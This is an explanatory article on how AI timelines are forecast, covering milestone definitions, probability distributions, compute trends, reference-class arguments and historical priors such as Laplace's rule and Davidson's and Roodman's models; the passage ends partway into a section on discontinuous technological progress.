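# Forecasting AI Timelines Without a Historical Precedent

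## What an AI timeline forecast predicts

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability, such as matching people at nearly all work, or have a stated effect on society. Governments, companies and researchers use timelines to judge how long they have to prepare. Nothing like these events has happened before, so forecasters have no historical record to rely on. They base their estimates on growth in computing power, tests of what AI systems can do, investment figures and expert opinion.

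Forecasters' answers lie decades apart. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), written in November 2026 for a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, predicted that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a standing panel that answered in April and May, gave 2050 as the date for "artificial general intelligence". The two dates are for different milestones and rest on different conditions, and each reduces a wide spread of probability to one year, so it is hard to tell from the dates alone how far the two groups disagree.

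### The milestones

The Automated Coder is the least demanding of the common targets. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines it as AI good enough that the leading AI company would rather give up its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. An Automated Coder can still be worse than a good engineer at parts of the job, as long as AI alone is more useful to the company than human programmers alone.

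Similarly, an AI system counts as a Superhuman AI Researcher if a company would rather rely on it alone for all its AI research than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Besides coding, this takes "research taste", the skill of choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) requires a Superhuman AI Researcher to also qualify as an Automated Coder, so by definition it cannot arrive before an Automated Coder does. A higher milestone is Top-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI, which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group's working test for TED-AI is whether it could automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare.

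Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the most familiar target and the vaguest. It roughly means AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as people, but forecasters define it differently. The expert panel defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of that occupation's useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labor. AGI in this sense is slightly less skilled than TED-AI. It is neither strictly more nor strictly less capable than the Superhuman AI Researcher, because a system could be excellent at AI research and poor at tax law, or good at every office job without matching the best researchers in any one field.

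Surveys of AI researchers have mostly been about high-level machine intelligence, or HLMI. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) told respondents that HLMI exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. That includes manual work such as wiring a house, so the definition is broader than the panel's AGI. They also asked about full automation of labor, when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Respondents put the two some seventy years apart, although the definitions suggest they should arrive at about the same time. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) instead uses HLMI to mean human-level machine intelligence, which only requires machines to beat the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks.

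The term "transformative AI" describes an effect, so it does not fit on this ladder. Karnofsky (2016) introduced it in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* for AI that brings about a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. A system short of AGI might bring about such a transition, and AGI might exist for some time without causing one. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser reported that most people who encountered the definition used by the foundation, which coined the term, misunderstood it.

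### When an ability exists and when it matters

Two forecasters can have the same AI capability in mind and still be predicting the dates of different events. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report with text drafted by language models and checked by researchers, separates three of these events. First, the capability exists, probably inside the company that built it. Later, people use it widely in products and ordinary work. Later still, it begins to have measurable effects on productivity, jobs or national security. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labor until 2045 may both be right.

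Forecasters must also predict how long the gaps will be. Sarma and colleagues point out that when American factories adopted electricity, productivity gains across the sector lagged by two to four decades. They also give reasons to expect less delay this time: companies can distribute software almost instantly, ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, and a sufficiently capable AI might help with its own deployment.

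Some survey questions concern a moment even before a system first exists. Grace and colleagues told respondents to consider "feasibility, not adoption". For individual tasks, feasible meant that one of the best-resourced labs could build the system in less than a year if it chose to. By contrast, the expert panel's AGI must be on the market, and the panel's question counts it only once more than half of the panelists agree that it exists. Reaching that agreement could easily take another year or two.

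### Reading a forecast as a distribution

Most careful forecasters spread their belief over many years, and the headline date summarises that spread. It is usually the median, the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. The 10th percentile is the date by which they give it a 10% chance of having happened, and the 90th percentile is the date by which they give it a 90% chance. The period between those two dates is an 80% interval, which means the forecaster sees a 20% chance that the event falls outside it.

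Take an invented forecaster who, at the end of 2026, holds these beliefs about some milestone:

| Period | Chance of arrival in the period | Chance of arrival by its end |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 10% |
| 2028 | 15% | 25% |
| 2029 | 12% | 37% |
| 2030 | 9% | 46% |
| 2031 | 7% | 53% |
| 2032–2040 | 25% | 78% |
| 2041–2060 | 12% | 90% |
| After 2060, or never | 10% | 100% |

The most likely single year, or mode, is 2028, but the forecaster gives only a 25% chance that the milestone will have arrived by the end of that year, and the median is 2031. The median is later than the mode because the earliest possible arrival is now and there is no latest one. Each distant year is unlikely, but the years after 2031 together hold 47% of the probability. Nearly every AI timeline has this long late tail. Forecasters seldom quote an average date because a forecast that puts some probability on "never"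 doesn't have one.

If the milestone is not reached in 2027 or 2028, the forecaster removes the 25% assigned to those years and scales up the remaining probabilities. If the probability for 2032–2040 is spread evenly over those years, the new median is about 2035. The median has moved four years later, although the forecaster has learned only that the milestone did not come early.

Real forecasts have the same lopsided shape. In December 2025, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project put the 10th percentile for an Automated Coder in mid-2027, the median in mid-2032 and the 90th percentile in 2085. The median is five years after the 10th percentile but more than fifty years before the 90th. The philosopher Toby Ord's *Broad Timelines* (2026) discusses a similar forecast for TED-AI, which Lifland's colleague Daniel Kokotajlo held early in 2026 and has since replaced. Its mode was 2028, with a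 27% chance of arrival by then, its median was 2030, and its 80% interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. Ord argues that if Kokotajlo had simply said "four years", almost everyone would have heard "between three and five".

Some newspapers have confused the mode of a timeline forecast with its median. When Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published the scenario *AI 2027* (2025), 2027 was their most likely year for AGI (the mode), and their medians were somewhat later. The group later released a new model, and several newspapers compared the new model's median-based dates with the old mode. AI Futures Project complained in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) that this comparison made the group's change of view look larger than it was.

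A survey's forecast also depends on how the organisers combined the answers. Grace and colleagues asked each respondent for three pairs of year and probability, fitted a smooth curve to them, and averaged everyone's curves. Their headline date is the year when the average curve reaches 50%, which may not match any respondent's view. The panel's 2050 is instead the median of the experts' answers.

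### Compute and doubling time

Much of the evidence about timelines concerns compute, the computing work that goes into training or running an AI system. Researchers measure it by counting floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are single calculations such as 3.5 × 7.1. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) warns against confusing this total with FLOPS, which measures a chip's speed in operations per second. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a model from the company xAI, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A person doing one calculation every second would need more than a billion times the age of the universe to finish that many.

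Totals like this have grown exponentially, meaning that they multiply by roughly the same factor each year instead of rising by the same amount. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Growth at that rate comes to 25-fold over two years and 125-fold over three. The doubling time expresses the same growth as a duration:

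doubling time = ln 2 ÷ ln 5 ≈ 0.43 years, or about 5.2 months

Some authors prefer orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, and on that scale fivefold growth is 0.7 a year.

The faster compute grows, the less a forecast date shifts when the forecaster misjudges how much compute a milestone needs. Suppose a milestone needs a hundred times more compute than the forecaster thought. If compute grows fivefold a year, the milestone arrives just under three years later than forecast. If compute grows only 1.5-fold a year, the delay is more than eleven years.

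Counting FLOPs alone leaves out improvements in algorithms. If a new training method reaches the same result with half the arithmetic, forecasters record the gain as a doubling of effective compute. This lets them compare training runs from different years on one scale.

### Conditional forecasts

Most timeline forecasts are conditional. The November forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. Grace and colleagues asked for dates on the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. To get an unconditional probability, readers need to estimate how likely the condition is to hold. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 60% chance by some date if nobody slows down, and a reader sees a 25% chance of a slowdown that would rule it out. The reader's overall probability is then 0.75 × 60%, or 45%. If the slowdown happens, the outcome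 doesn't test the forecaster's 60%, which applied only if there was no slowdown.

The expert panel's date is conditional too. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The experts gave a median date of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039, on the assumption that this happens. For a person who gave exactly those answers, the unconditional chances are 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050.

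This allows a fairer comparison of the two opening forecasts. Alongside their forecast for the Superhuman AI Researcher, Lifland and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance that TED-AI would arrive before 2028, and TED-AI is if anything a harder target than the panel's AGI. The panel's requirements about sale, price and agreement could plausibly add a few years, but they can hardly account for the difference between roughly even odds before 2028 and one chance in five by 2039. The half-year between the two forecasts doesn't seem to explain it either, even in a period of fast progress, because Kokotajlo had already given even odds in August of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. Most of the gap seems to be real disagreement about what the evidence implies.

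## Why no past technology gives a base rate

People who disagree about how long something will take can often settle the matter by checking how long similar things took. For AI timelines, people have proposed many precedents, but none is similar enough to AGI to base a forecast on, and they imply very different dates.

### How reference class forecasting works

*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) retells a story about the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who joined a team writing a new high-school curriculum in Israel. Each member wrote down an estimate of the time remaining, and the estimates ranged from 18 to 30 months. A colleague then asked the team's curriculum expert to think of similar teams at the same stage. The expert replied that about 40% of them had given up and that none of the others had finished in less than seven years. The team continued and finished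 eight years later, but schools rarely used the curriculum.

The expert had known about those other teams all along. In *Intuitive Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) found that people rely on the details of the case at hand, even when they have few, and neglect the record of similar cases. Later writers call forecasting from the details the "inside view" and forecasting from the record the "outside view".

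The inside view is especially unreliable for planning because many things can go wrong. If twenty independent events could each delay a building, and each has a 5% chance of happening, the chance of at least one delay is 64%. Planners who consider each event separately will tend to dismiss it as unlikely. The completion times of past buildings already include delays from strikes and late deliveries, so a forecaster who starts from those times doesn't need to foresee any particular delay.

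In reference class forecasting, the forecaster picks a set of similar past projects, works out how their outcomes were spread, and places the new project within that spread. Flyvbjerg, who studies large infrastructure projects, reports that rail projects cost 44.7% more than forecast on average, bridges and tunnels 33.8% more, and roads 20.4% more. Forecasts had not improved over the seventy years of data. According to *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013), planners first used the method in 2004, for a proposed tram line in Edinburgh, and later applied it to Crossrail, a £16 billion railway in London.

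Kahneman and Tversky also worked out how far a forecaster should depart from the average of the class:

forecast = class average + ρ × (intuitive estimate − class average)

Here ρ is the correlation between past intuitions and past outcomes. Suppose an editor expects a novel to sell 12,000 copies, novels of that type sell 4,000 on average, and ρ is 0.6. The forecast is then 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800. If the editor's past hunches had no correlation with sales, ρ would be 0 and the forecast for every novel of that type would be 4,000. Someone forecasting AGI has an intuitive estimate, but no average for similar cases and no record from which to calculate ρ.

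### The reference class problem

Even an editor forecasting a book's sales has to choose a reference class. Kahneman and Tversky considered books by the same author, books on the same topic and books of the same general type. The broadest class has the most data but includes books with little in common. The author's earlier books are a closer comparison, but there may be only two or three. Each class has a different average, and the editor can't tell from the sales figures which one to use.

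Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Alan Hájek argues that versions of it also arise for theories that don't define probability as frequency, contrary to what some believe, and that the theories that avoid it leave unclear why probability should guide anyone's beliefs or actions. In his view, part of the problem disappears if every probability is conditional. A person can have one chance of dying within ten years given that they smoke and another given that they run marathons, and the two numbers don't conflict. But an insurer assessing a marathon runner who smokes still needs a single number, and Hájek concedes that this practical part of the problem remains. Using more facts about the runner helps only up to a point, because the class shrinks until it contains one person and gives no useful frequency.

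*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* describes statistical tools that can reduce the reference class problem across a large batch of predictions. These tools can't solve it for any individual case, including the arrival of AGI.

### What makes AI a hard case

Kahneman and Tversky accepted that many prediction problems, such as when an effective cure for leukemia will be found, are "essentially unique", with little or no record to consult. AGI is similar. It has never been built, so its observed frequency is zero, but that doesn't tell us how far off it is. The observed frequency of powered flight was also zero in 1902, a year before the Wright brothers first flew.

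The leukemia example also shows the problem with a loosely defined target. Doctors can now usually cure children with the most common childhood form, but some adult forms still kill most patients, so even with hindsight the question asked in 1977 has no single answer. The question of when AGI arrives could easily have no single answer either. Sarma and colleagues point out that a system that outperforms people in 80% of domains might be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what the other 20% contains.

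AI forecasters also get no feedback on the question they care about. Weather forecasters give accurate ranges for the next day's temperature, which Kahneman and Tversky attribute to repetition and quick feedback. Most people do much worse. In the studies Kahneman and Tversky reviewed, people gave ranges they were 98% sure of, but the true value typically fell outside more than 25% of the time. People were more overconfident when they knew less. They missed with 28% of their ranges for the distance from New Delhi to Peking, compared with 15% for the almost equal distance from London to Tel Aviv, which they knew more about. No forecast of AGI's arrival has ever come true, and Sarma and colleagues warn that skill on short, well-specified questions may not carry over. It would be surprising if most published intervals for AGI were wide enough.

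AI may speed up its own development. Engineers have used computers to design better computers for decades, but people have still done most of the thinking. If AI takes over much of the research, the pace of past research, including past AI research, becomes a poor guide to future progress.

### Electricity and "normal technology"

Economists often compare AI to electricity or steam, which they call general-purpose technologies because so many industries can use them. *A New Industrial Revolution?* (Kishtainy, 2025) contrasts steam power with better bread ovens, which help only bakers.

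American factories began using electric motors in the 1880s but didn't see large productivity gains until the 1920s. At first, most owners replaced the steam engine with one big motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to every machine. The gains came once they gave each machine its own motor and arranged the floor to suit the work, which often required a new building.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor use this kind of history as a guide to AI. They count electricity and the internet as "normal", so they aren't claiming that AI will matter little. They treat advances in AI methods, the building of useful applications and widespread adoption as separate processes, and they expect adoption to be slow because organizations have to restructure. In his slides for *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan writes that AI's transformative effects will unfold "over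 decades."

Factory electrification and computers are a reasonable reference class for how technologies diffuse. Computers filled offices in the 1980s, but American productivity growth didn't pick up until the mid-1990s. In both cases, though, the delay is measured from a point when the technology already worked. Nobody could have used the record of factory electrification to predict when someone would invent a good motor, and it can't be used to predict when AGI will exist for the same reason.

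The essay's critics doubt that AI will follow the historical record even in how it diffuses. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that Narayanan and Kapoor move too quickly from "impacts arrive gradually" to the conclusion that AI is continuous with past technologies. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* suggests that AI might differ from them in its effect on work. When machines replaced muscle power, people could turn to brain work, but it isn't clear what they would turn to if machines replaced that too.

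A stronger reply is that AGI, as usually defined, could do much of the planning and teaching that reorganization requires. Factory owners had to wait while people worked out new layouts, taught them to others and raised the money to build them. AGI would still have to wait for construction, permits and cautious customers, so a shorter lag seems likelier than no lag. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor's own follow-up, stresses that the social effects of powerful technologies are hard to predict from the technology alone, which is a reason not to treat the forty years of electrification as a constant.

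### Powered flight and the atomic bomb

Flight and the atomic bomb are better analogues for the arrival of a capability, since each was first achieved on a clear date. In October 1903 the *New York Times* suggested that a working flying machine might take one million to ten million years, and the Wright brothers flew that December. Wilbur Wright later said he had told his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years.

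Experts can be badly wrong just before a breakthrough, but that doesn't tell us when AGI will arrive. The length of the wait for flight depends on when one starts counting. George Cayley sketched an aircraft with fixed wings and a separate tail in 1799, 104 years before the Wrights' flight. Otto Lilienthal began his glider flights in 1891, 12 years before it. Adding Cayley's interval to 1956, when the field of AI got its name, gives 2060. Adding Lilienthal's interval to 2012, when neural networks began to win image-recognition contests, gives 2024. Also, unlike flight, AGI is not a single ability that any bystander could recognize.

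In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Chemists in Berlin split the uranium nucleus in December 1938, and the United States tested an atomic bomb less than seven years later, in July 1945. Most of the world learned of the project only when one was dropped on Hiroshima. For AI, the case suggests that a well-funded effort can go from a key discovery to a working device within a few years, and that outsiders may see little of it.

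The builders of the atomic bomb had a theory of what they needed. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated how much uranium-235 would sustain an explosion. Their figure was far too low, but it estimated a real physical threshold, so later measurements could correct it. AI researchers have no accepted theory of how much compute, or what else, AGI requires. People also remember flight and the bomb as analogues partly because they succeeded, which biases the sample. A fairer sample would include unfinished projects such as fusion power, which physicists have worked on since the 1950s and which no power station yet runs on.

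### Earlier AI booms

AI's own history looks like the closest reference class, and it supports pessimistic forecasts. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Funding shrank in the 1970s, recovered in the 1980s when companies bought expert systems, which were programs that applied rules written by hand, and shrank again when those systems proved brittle and costly to maintain. A forecaster who counts only these two booms, both of which ended in "AI winters" without producing AGI, might reasonably expect a third winter.

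But two cases are very few, and the present boom differs from both. Sarma and colleagues estimate that Cyc, the most ambitious expert-system project of the 1980s, received roughly $500 million over a decade. Large technology companies now spend more than a hundred times that on AI infrastructure every year. The difference in method probably matters more. Expert systems improved only as fast as people could write rules, whereas developers have kept improving current systems by adding compute and data. The early optimism may also have been less extreme than its reputation suggests. Karnofsky's *AI Timelines* cites research that found that AI hype peaked between 1956 and 1973 and that later accounts commonly exaggerate it.

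### The industrial revolution and the dispute over method

The economist Robin Hanson instead treats the industrial revolution as the latest of four jumps in the rate of growth (*Outside View of Singularity*, 2008). The dates and doubling times below are his, and the last column follows from them.

| Growth mode | Began | Doubling time | Faster than the mode before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 550 million BC | 34 million years | – |
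| Hunting | 2 million BC | 230,000 years | about 150 times |
| Farming | 4700 BC | 860 years | about 270 times |
| Industry | 1730 | 58 years at first, now about 15 | about 60 times |

Hanson turns this table into a forecast by counting doublings instead of years. *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes* (Hanson 1998) estimates that each economic mode multiplied world product by a few hundred, which takes eight or nine doublings. The industrial economy has doubled roughly that many times. The paper concludes that this "weakly suggests" a new and much faster mode within a century. By 2008, Hanson thought the world was "perhaps overdue" for one, in which the economy would double in a week to a month.

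Four jumps are a tiny sample. The quantity that doubles also changes from row to row, from brain size to population to the size of the economy, and Hanson admits in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* that the older eras are more speculative. The calculation also doesn't depend on AI. Something else could cause a new growth mode, and AGI could arrive without one.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, objects to the whole approach. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* (2005), part of a mailing-list exchange with Hanson, he argued that an outside view needs many past cases of nearly the same thing, and concluded, "There is no outside view of when AI will arrive." His later essay *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* gives the example of students who expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline and finished one day before. A student's past essays are a good guide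 to the next one because the same person is doing the same sort of task. Yudkowsky compares this to drawing another ball from a barrel that has already produced many similar balls.

AI has no agreed reference class, so each side can choose the one that suits it. Yudkowsky calls this "reference class tennis". One contributor to the same site had classed AI-driven upheaval with beliefs in a coming new world, which the contributor said had never come true. Hanson classed it with past jumps in growth and concluded that another jump was due. If forced to choose, Yudkowsky would compare it to the origin of life and the arrival of human design, which suggest that anyone who expects the future to resemble the past will look far too cautious.

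Even one person's habits of reasoning can produce conflicting outside views. In *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, a podcast with the AI researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, a speaker says that extrapolating the share of the economy that AI has automated so far would put full automation centuries away. The speaker disagrees with that result but names Hanson as someone who likes this kind of extrapolation. The growth jumps, which also come from the historical record, point to a transformation within a century.

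In reply to the essay, Hanson argued that inside and outside views lie on a continuum, and that the useful question is how well grounded each side's concepts are. "Intelligence" and "self-improving" are also abstractions, and Hanson wanted to see how people who relied on them had fared. This is a fair challenge. Yudkowsky prefers to reason about causes and make only weak, qualitative predictions, such as that some AI will eventually improve itself very rapidly. That avoids false precision, but a prediction without a date is little help to a government that has to decide what to do before 2030. The curriculum team, too, could have given sensible causal reasons for expecting to finish within 30 months.

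Yudkowsky has the stronger argument on the narrow point that history doesn't supply a date for AGI. In *Taboo “Outside View”*, Kokotajlo adds that people often use the good reputation of reference class forecasting to justify looser methods that haven't earned it. The experiments on essays and the data on railways support forecasting from many closely similar cases, but they give much less support to forecasting from four growth jumps.

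### Is "unprecedented" an overclaim?

Every invention was once new, and people absorbed in a project tend to overrate how unusual it is. Kahneman and Tversky found that factors that make a problem seem unique encourage forecasters to ignore the record of past cases. Flyvbjerg argues that the outside view helps most with projects an organization has never tried before, since most of those are new only to that organization. Hanson recalls claims that the old rules didn't apply to the dot-com economy. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, complain that some writers on AGI treat it more as a kind of alchemy than as a technology.

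In 2005 Hanson suggested using past claims of uniqueness as a reference class. Someone could collect predictions of events that the predictor called unprecedented, and check how often and how soon those events happened. Yudkowsky answered that no such list exists, and that whoever compiled one would recall the successes or failures that supported the conclusion they wanted. A compiler with no stake in the answer might do better, but would still have to decide which predictions count.

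Kahneman and Tversky expected the complaint that their method almost never predicts an exceptional outcome. They answered that a fallible forecaster can catch a few exceptions only by raising many false alarms. For a publisher, those false alarms usually cost too much. With AGI, a missed warning might do far more harm than a false one, which is a good reason to prepare early but doesn't make an early arrival any more likely.

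Kahneman and Tversky recommended forecasting a different quantity when a product is too novel to compare directly with others. For example, two unrelated inventions may have overrun their budgets by comparable percentages even if their costs have nothing in common. This approach works for parts of the AI question, since forecasters can look up how long factories took to profit from electric motors, or how late large construction projects usually finish. But nobody has yet found a quantity with good historical data that can stand in for the date when AI will match people at most cognitive work.

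## What can still be estimated from history alone

Forecasters know how long people have been trying to build AGI and that nobody has succeeded. They also have long records of economic growth and of progress in other technologies. They can use this history to form a prior, the probability a person should hold before looking at what current AI systems can do.

### Laplace's rule of succession

The simplest prior comes from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen every day so far. Laplace treated each day as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success, and assumed at the start that every value of that chance between 0 and 1 was equally likely. After n trials with s successes, the chance of success on the next trial is then

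(s + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

To apply this to AGI, count each year since the field began in 1956 as a trial. By the end of 2026 there have been 70 trials and no successes, so the chance of success in 2027 is 1/72 and the chance of another failure is 71/72. If 2027 fails too, the chance of failure in 2028 is 72/73, and so on. The chance of ten more failures in a row is

71/72 × 72/73 × … × 80/81 = 71/81

The chance of AGI within ten years is therefore 1 − 71/81, or about 12%.

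That figure depends heavily on the start date. A forecaster could count from 1956, from about 2000 (when computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable), or from the neural-network breakthrough of 2012.

| Count starts in | Failed years by the end of 2026 | Chance of AGI by the end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 226 | 4% |
| 1956 | 70 | 12% |
| 2000 | 26 | 27% |
| 2012 | 14 | 40% |

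The estimate that starts from 1956 stays between 11% and 13% whether a trial is a month, a year or a decade, but it changes a great deal if we count effort instead of time. Suppose each trial is a year of work by one researcher, and the running total of such years grows by 11% annually. The total will nearly triple by 2036, so most of the trials made by then will fall in the next ten years, and the rule gives a chance of about 65%. This is the reference class problem again, because Laplace's rule doesn't determine which count to use.

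### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Laplace's rule also makes early success at AGI absurdly likely. AGI here means programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Someone using the rule in 1956 would have estimated a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and a 91% chance within ten years, although ambitious research hardly ever succeeds that fast. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, kept Laplace's method but replaced the 50% with a much lower figure based on other research efforts.

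Davidson calls this starting figure the first-trial probability. If it is 1/N, then after n failures the chance of success on the next trial is

1 ÷ (N + n)

Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2. Another setting controls how quickly failures lower the estimate, but changing it makes little difference within the range Davidson thinks reasonable.

Davidson used four reference classes to choose N, and described the resulting arguments as fairly weak. Eleven ambitious goals achieved by scientific fields took a median of 75 years, but the list excludes failures, so Davidson took it to support anything from 1/300 to 1/50. Mathematicians have solved notable conjectures at a rate of about 1 in 170 per year, though proving a conjecture is not much like building AGI. Technologies that transformed work and society have been rare enough to suggest a figure below 1/130. Scientists in 2020 were working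 on perhaps ten transformative technologies, and if each had a chance of success above 1/100 a year, that would imply an implausible number of breakthroughs. Davidson settled on 1/300, with a range from 1/1000 to 1/100.

If each year since 1956 counts as a trial and the initial yearly chance of success is 1/300, the chance of AGI between 2020 and 2036 is 4.2%. The 64 years of failure up to 2020 lowered the yearly chance only from 1/300 to 1/364, because someone who expected AGI to take centuries would also expect decades of failure. This weakens the common argument that AGI must be far off because people have tried for so long. The record of failure alone can't justify a chance as low as 1% by 2036, so anyone who gave that estimate must have thought AGI extremely hard from the outset. The start date also matters less, since moving it from 1956 to 2000 raises the estimate only from 4.2% to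 4.8%.

Davidson then counted effort instead of years. In one version, a trial is a 1% increase in the total researcher-years ever spent on AI. Davidson set the first-trial probability so that a field growing at 4.3% a year, the average for American research since 1930, would give the same answer as counting years. AI research was growing at about 11% a year, so each year contains more trials and the chance by 2036 rises to 8%. In another version, a trial is a 1% increase in the most compute anyone has used to develop a single AI system. This version gives 15%, because chips were getting cheaper and companies were spending more on them.

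The final estimate is a weighted average. Davidson initially gave each of the three ways of counting a weight of 30%, and gave 10% to the possibility that AGI can't be built. He then reduced the weight of the versions that had made AGI by 2020 look likely. The result was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, within a range of 1% to 18% depending on the inputs, and a 20% chance by 2100. Karnofsky gives the corresponding figure for 2060 as 13%.

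Those numbers date from early 2021, and they are lower now because AGI has not arrived since. Davidson calculated that the 8% would fall to 4.6% if there was still no AGI by 2025. But training compute has grown much faster than Davidson assumed. The central estimate was that by 2036 the largest training run would cost $1 billion and compute would be a hundred times cheaper than in 2020, which implies about 22,000 times the compute OpenAI used for its language model GPT-3 in 2020. By 2025, Grok 4 had used about 1,700 times as much as GPT-3. On a logarithmic scale, roughly three-quarters of the growth expected over sixteen years happened in the first five.

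A rough calculation shows that fast growth in compute has about made up for the years without success. For one version of the compute count, Davidson's results were a 7% chance of AGI by 2036 if spending grew slowly and 13% if it grew fast. They imply that in 2020 each further 1% increase in compute had about a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing AGI. The failures between GPT-3 and Grok 4 reduce that to about 1 in 11,000. If the largest training run grows another thousandfold by 2036, it will pass through about 700 such increases, and the chance of AGI is 6%. If it grows fivefold a year for ten more years, the chance is 13%. Even with fast growth, this kind of prior gives a chance far below the even odds that some forecasters now give for the next few years.

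Davidson's framework treats AI research as a series of independent trials, which Davidson accepts is a simplification. As a check, Davidson also modelled AGI as a sequence of steps that researchers must complete in order. This made success much less likely in the early years, but after a few decades the two models agreed to within a factor of two, so the simplification does little harm. In a comment on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, one reader calls the whole framework useless because AI research has no clear "first trial" to which anyone could give a sensible probability. The framework's weaker point is its first-trial probability of 1/300, which rests on judgement. Davidson thinks a reasonable person could differ from the reference-class figures by a factor of three or more in either direction. With years as trials, a first-trial probability of 1/100 gives an 8.9%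 chance of AGI by 2036, 1/300 gives 4.2%, and 1/1000 gives 1.5%.

### Projecting the growth of the world economy

Economic history offers a much longer record. Hanson divided it into separate eras of steady growth, whereas Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fitted a single accelerating curve to estimates of world output since 10,000 BCE. Leaving out random shocks and a small correction for depreciation, the model is

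growth rate of output = s × (output)ᴮ

If B is zero, the economy grows at a constant rate, and if B is above zero, its growth rate rises as it gets bigger. Economists have a plausible explanation for the second case. A larger population has more ideas, everyone can copy a good idea, and for most of history the extra output fed more people, who had more ideas in turn.

Roodman's preferred estimate of B is 0.55. Each time output doubles, the growth rate then rises by a factor of 2⁰·⁵⁵, or about 1.46, so each doubling takes only 68% as long as the one before. World output last doubled between 2000 and 2019. If this pattern held, the next doubling would take 13 years, the one after that 9, and the one after that 6. Infinitely many such doublings would fit into about 41 years, so output would become infinite around 2060. Roodman's full model gives an earlier median date, 2047, because at today's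 level of output it predicts faster growth than the world has recently had. Other choices of data give medians between 2041 and 2060. Davidson's *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* restates the result as a 50% chance that the world economy will be growing by at least 30% a year by 2043.

Output can't become infinite, and Roodman doesn't claim that it will. Energy from the sun and the earth's interior limits what the economy can produce, and the model leaves out this limit. When Roodman added natural resources that economic activity uses up, one simulated economy began to grow explosively and then collapsed to nothing. Roodman concludes that the world economy is probably less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest, and that AI is the most plausible cause of a large acceleration.

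Projections like this also have a poor record. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve to world population and found that it became infinite on Friday 13 November 2026, a date that has now passed. Growth in world output has fallen further and further behind Roodman's curve since 1960. Extending the data by nineteen years, from 2000 to 2019, delays the median date by sixteen years, from 2031 to 2047.

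Ship sizes once followed a similar curve. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes how the Royal Navy's largest ships grew on a trend that, if extended, would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s. At about that time, the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel built the *Great Eastern*, which weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It lost money for years, and by many measures nobody built a larger ship for forty years.

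The best explanation for the slowdown in economic growth is that people began having fewer children as they got richer. In the late nineteenth century, extra output stopped leading to more people, which broke the loop that had been speeding growth up. Davidson's second report, Open Philanthropy's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth*, argues that capital and technology alone don't have strong enough returns to keep growth accelerating. AI that could replace human workers might restore the loop, since a richer economy could build more of it, which could then produce more output and more ideas.

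This explanation makes explosive growth plausible once AGI exists, but it also means we can't use growth data to estimate when AGI will arrive. Roodman's curve gives a date only if the old loop is still running, and it hasn't been for more than a century. Davidson, whom Karnofsky quotes, concludes only that economics provides no good reason to dismiss the possibility of transformative AI this century. That is still useful against someone who rejects early timelines because the economy has never grown by 30% a year. The steady growth of the last 150 years is a short part of a record that includes large accelerations.

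### Sudden jumps in other technologies

Any forecast that extends a trend could be wrong because the technology suddenly jumps ahead. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) looked for such jumps in the past and measured each one in years of progress at the earlier rate. If a machine's performance had been rising by two units a year and then rose from 600 to 800 in five years, it made 100 years of progress in five, a jump of 95 years.

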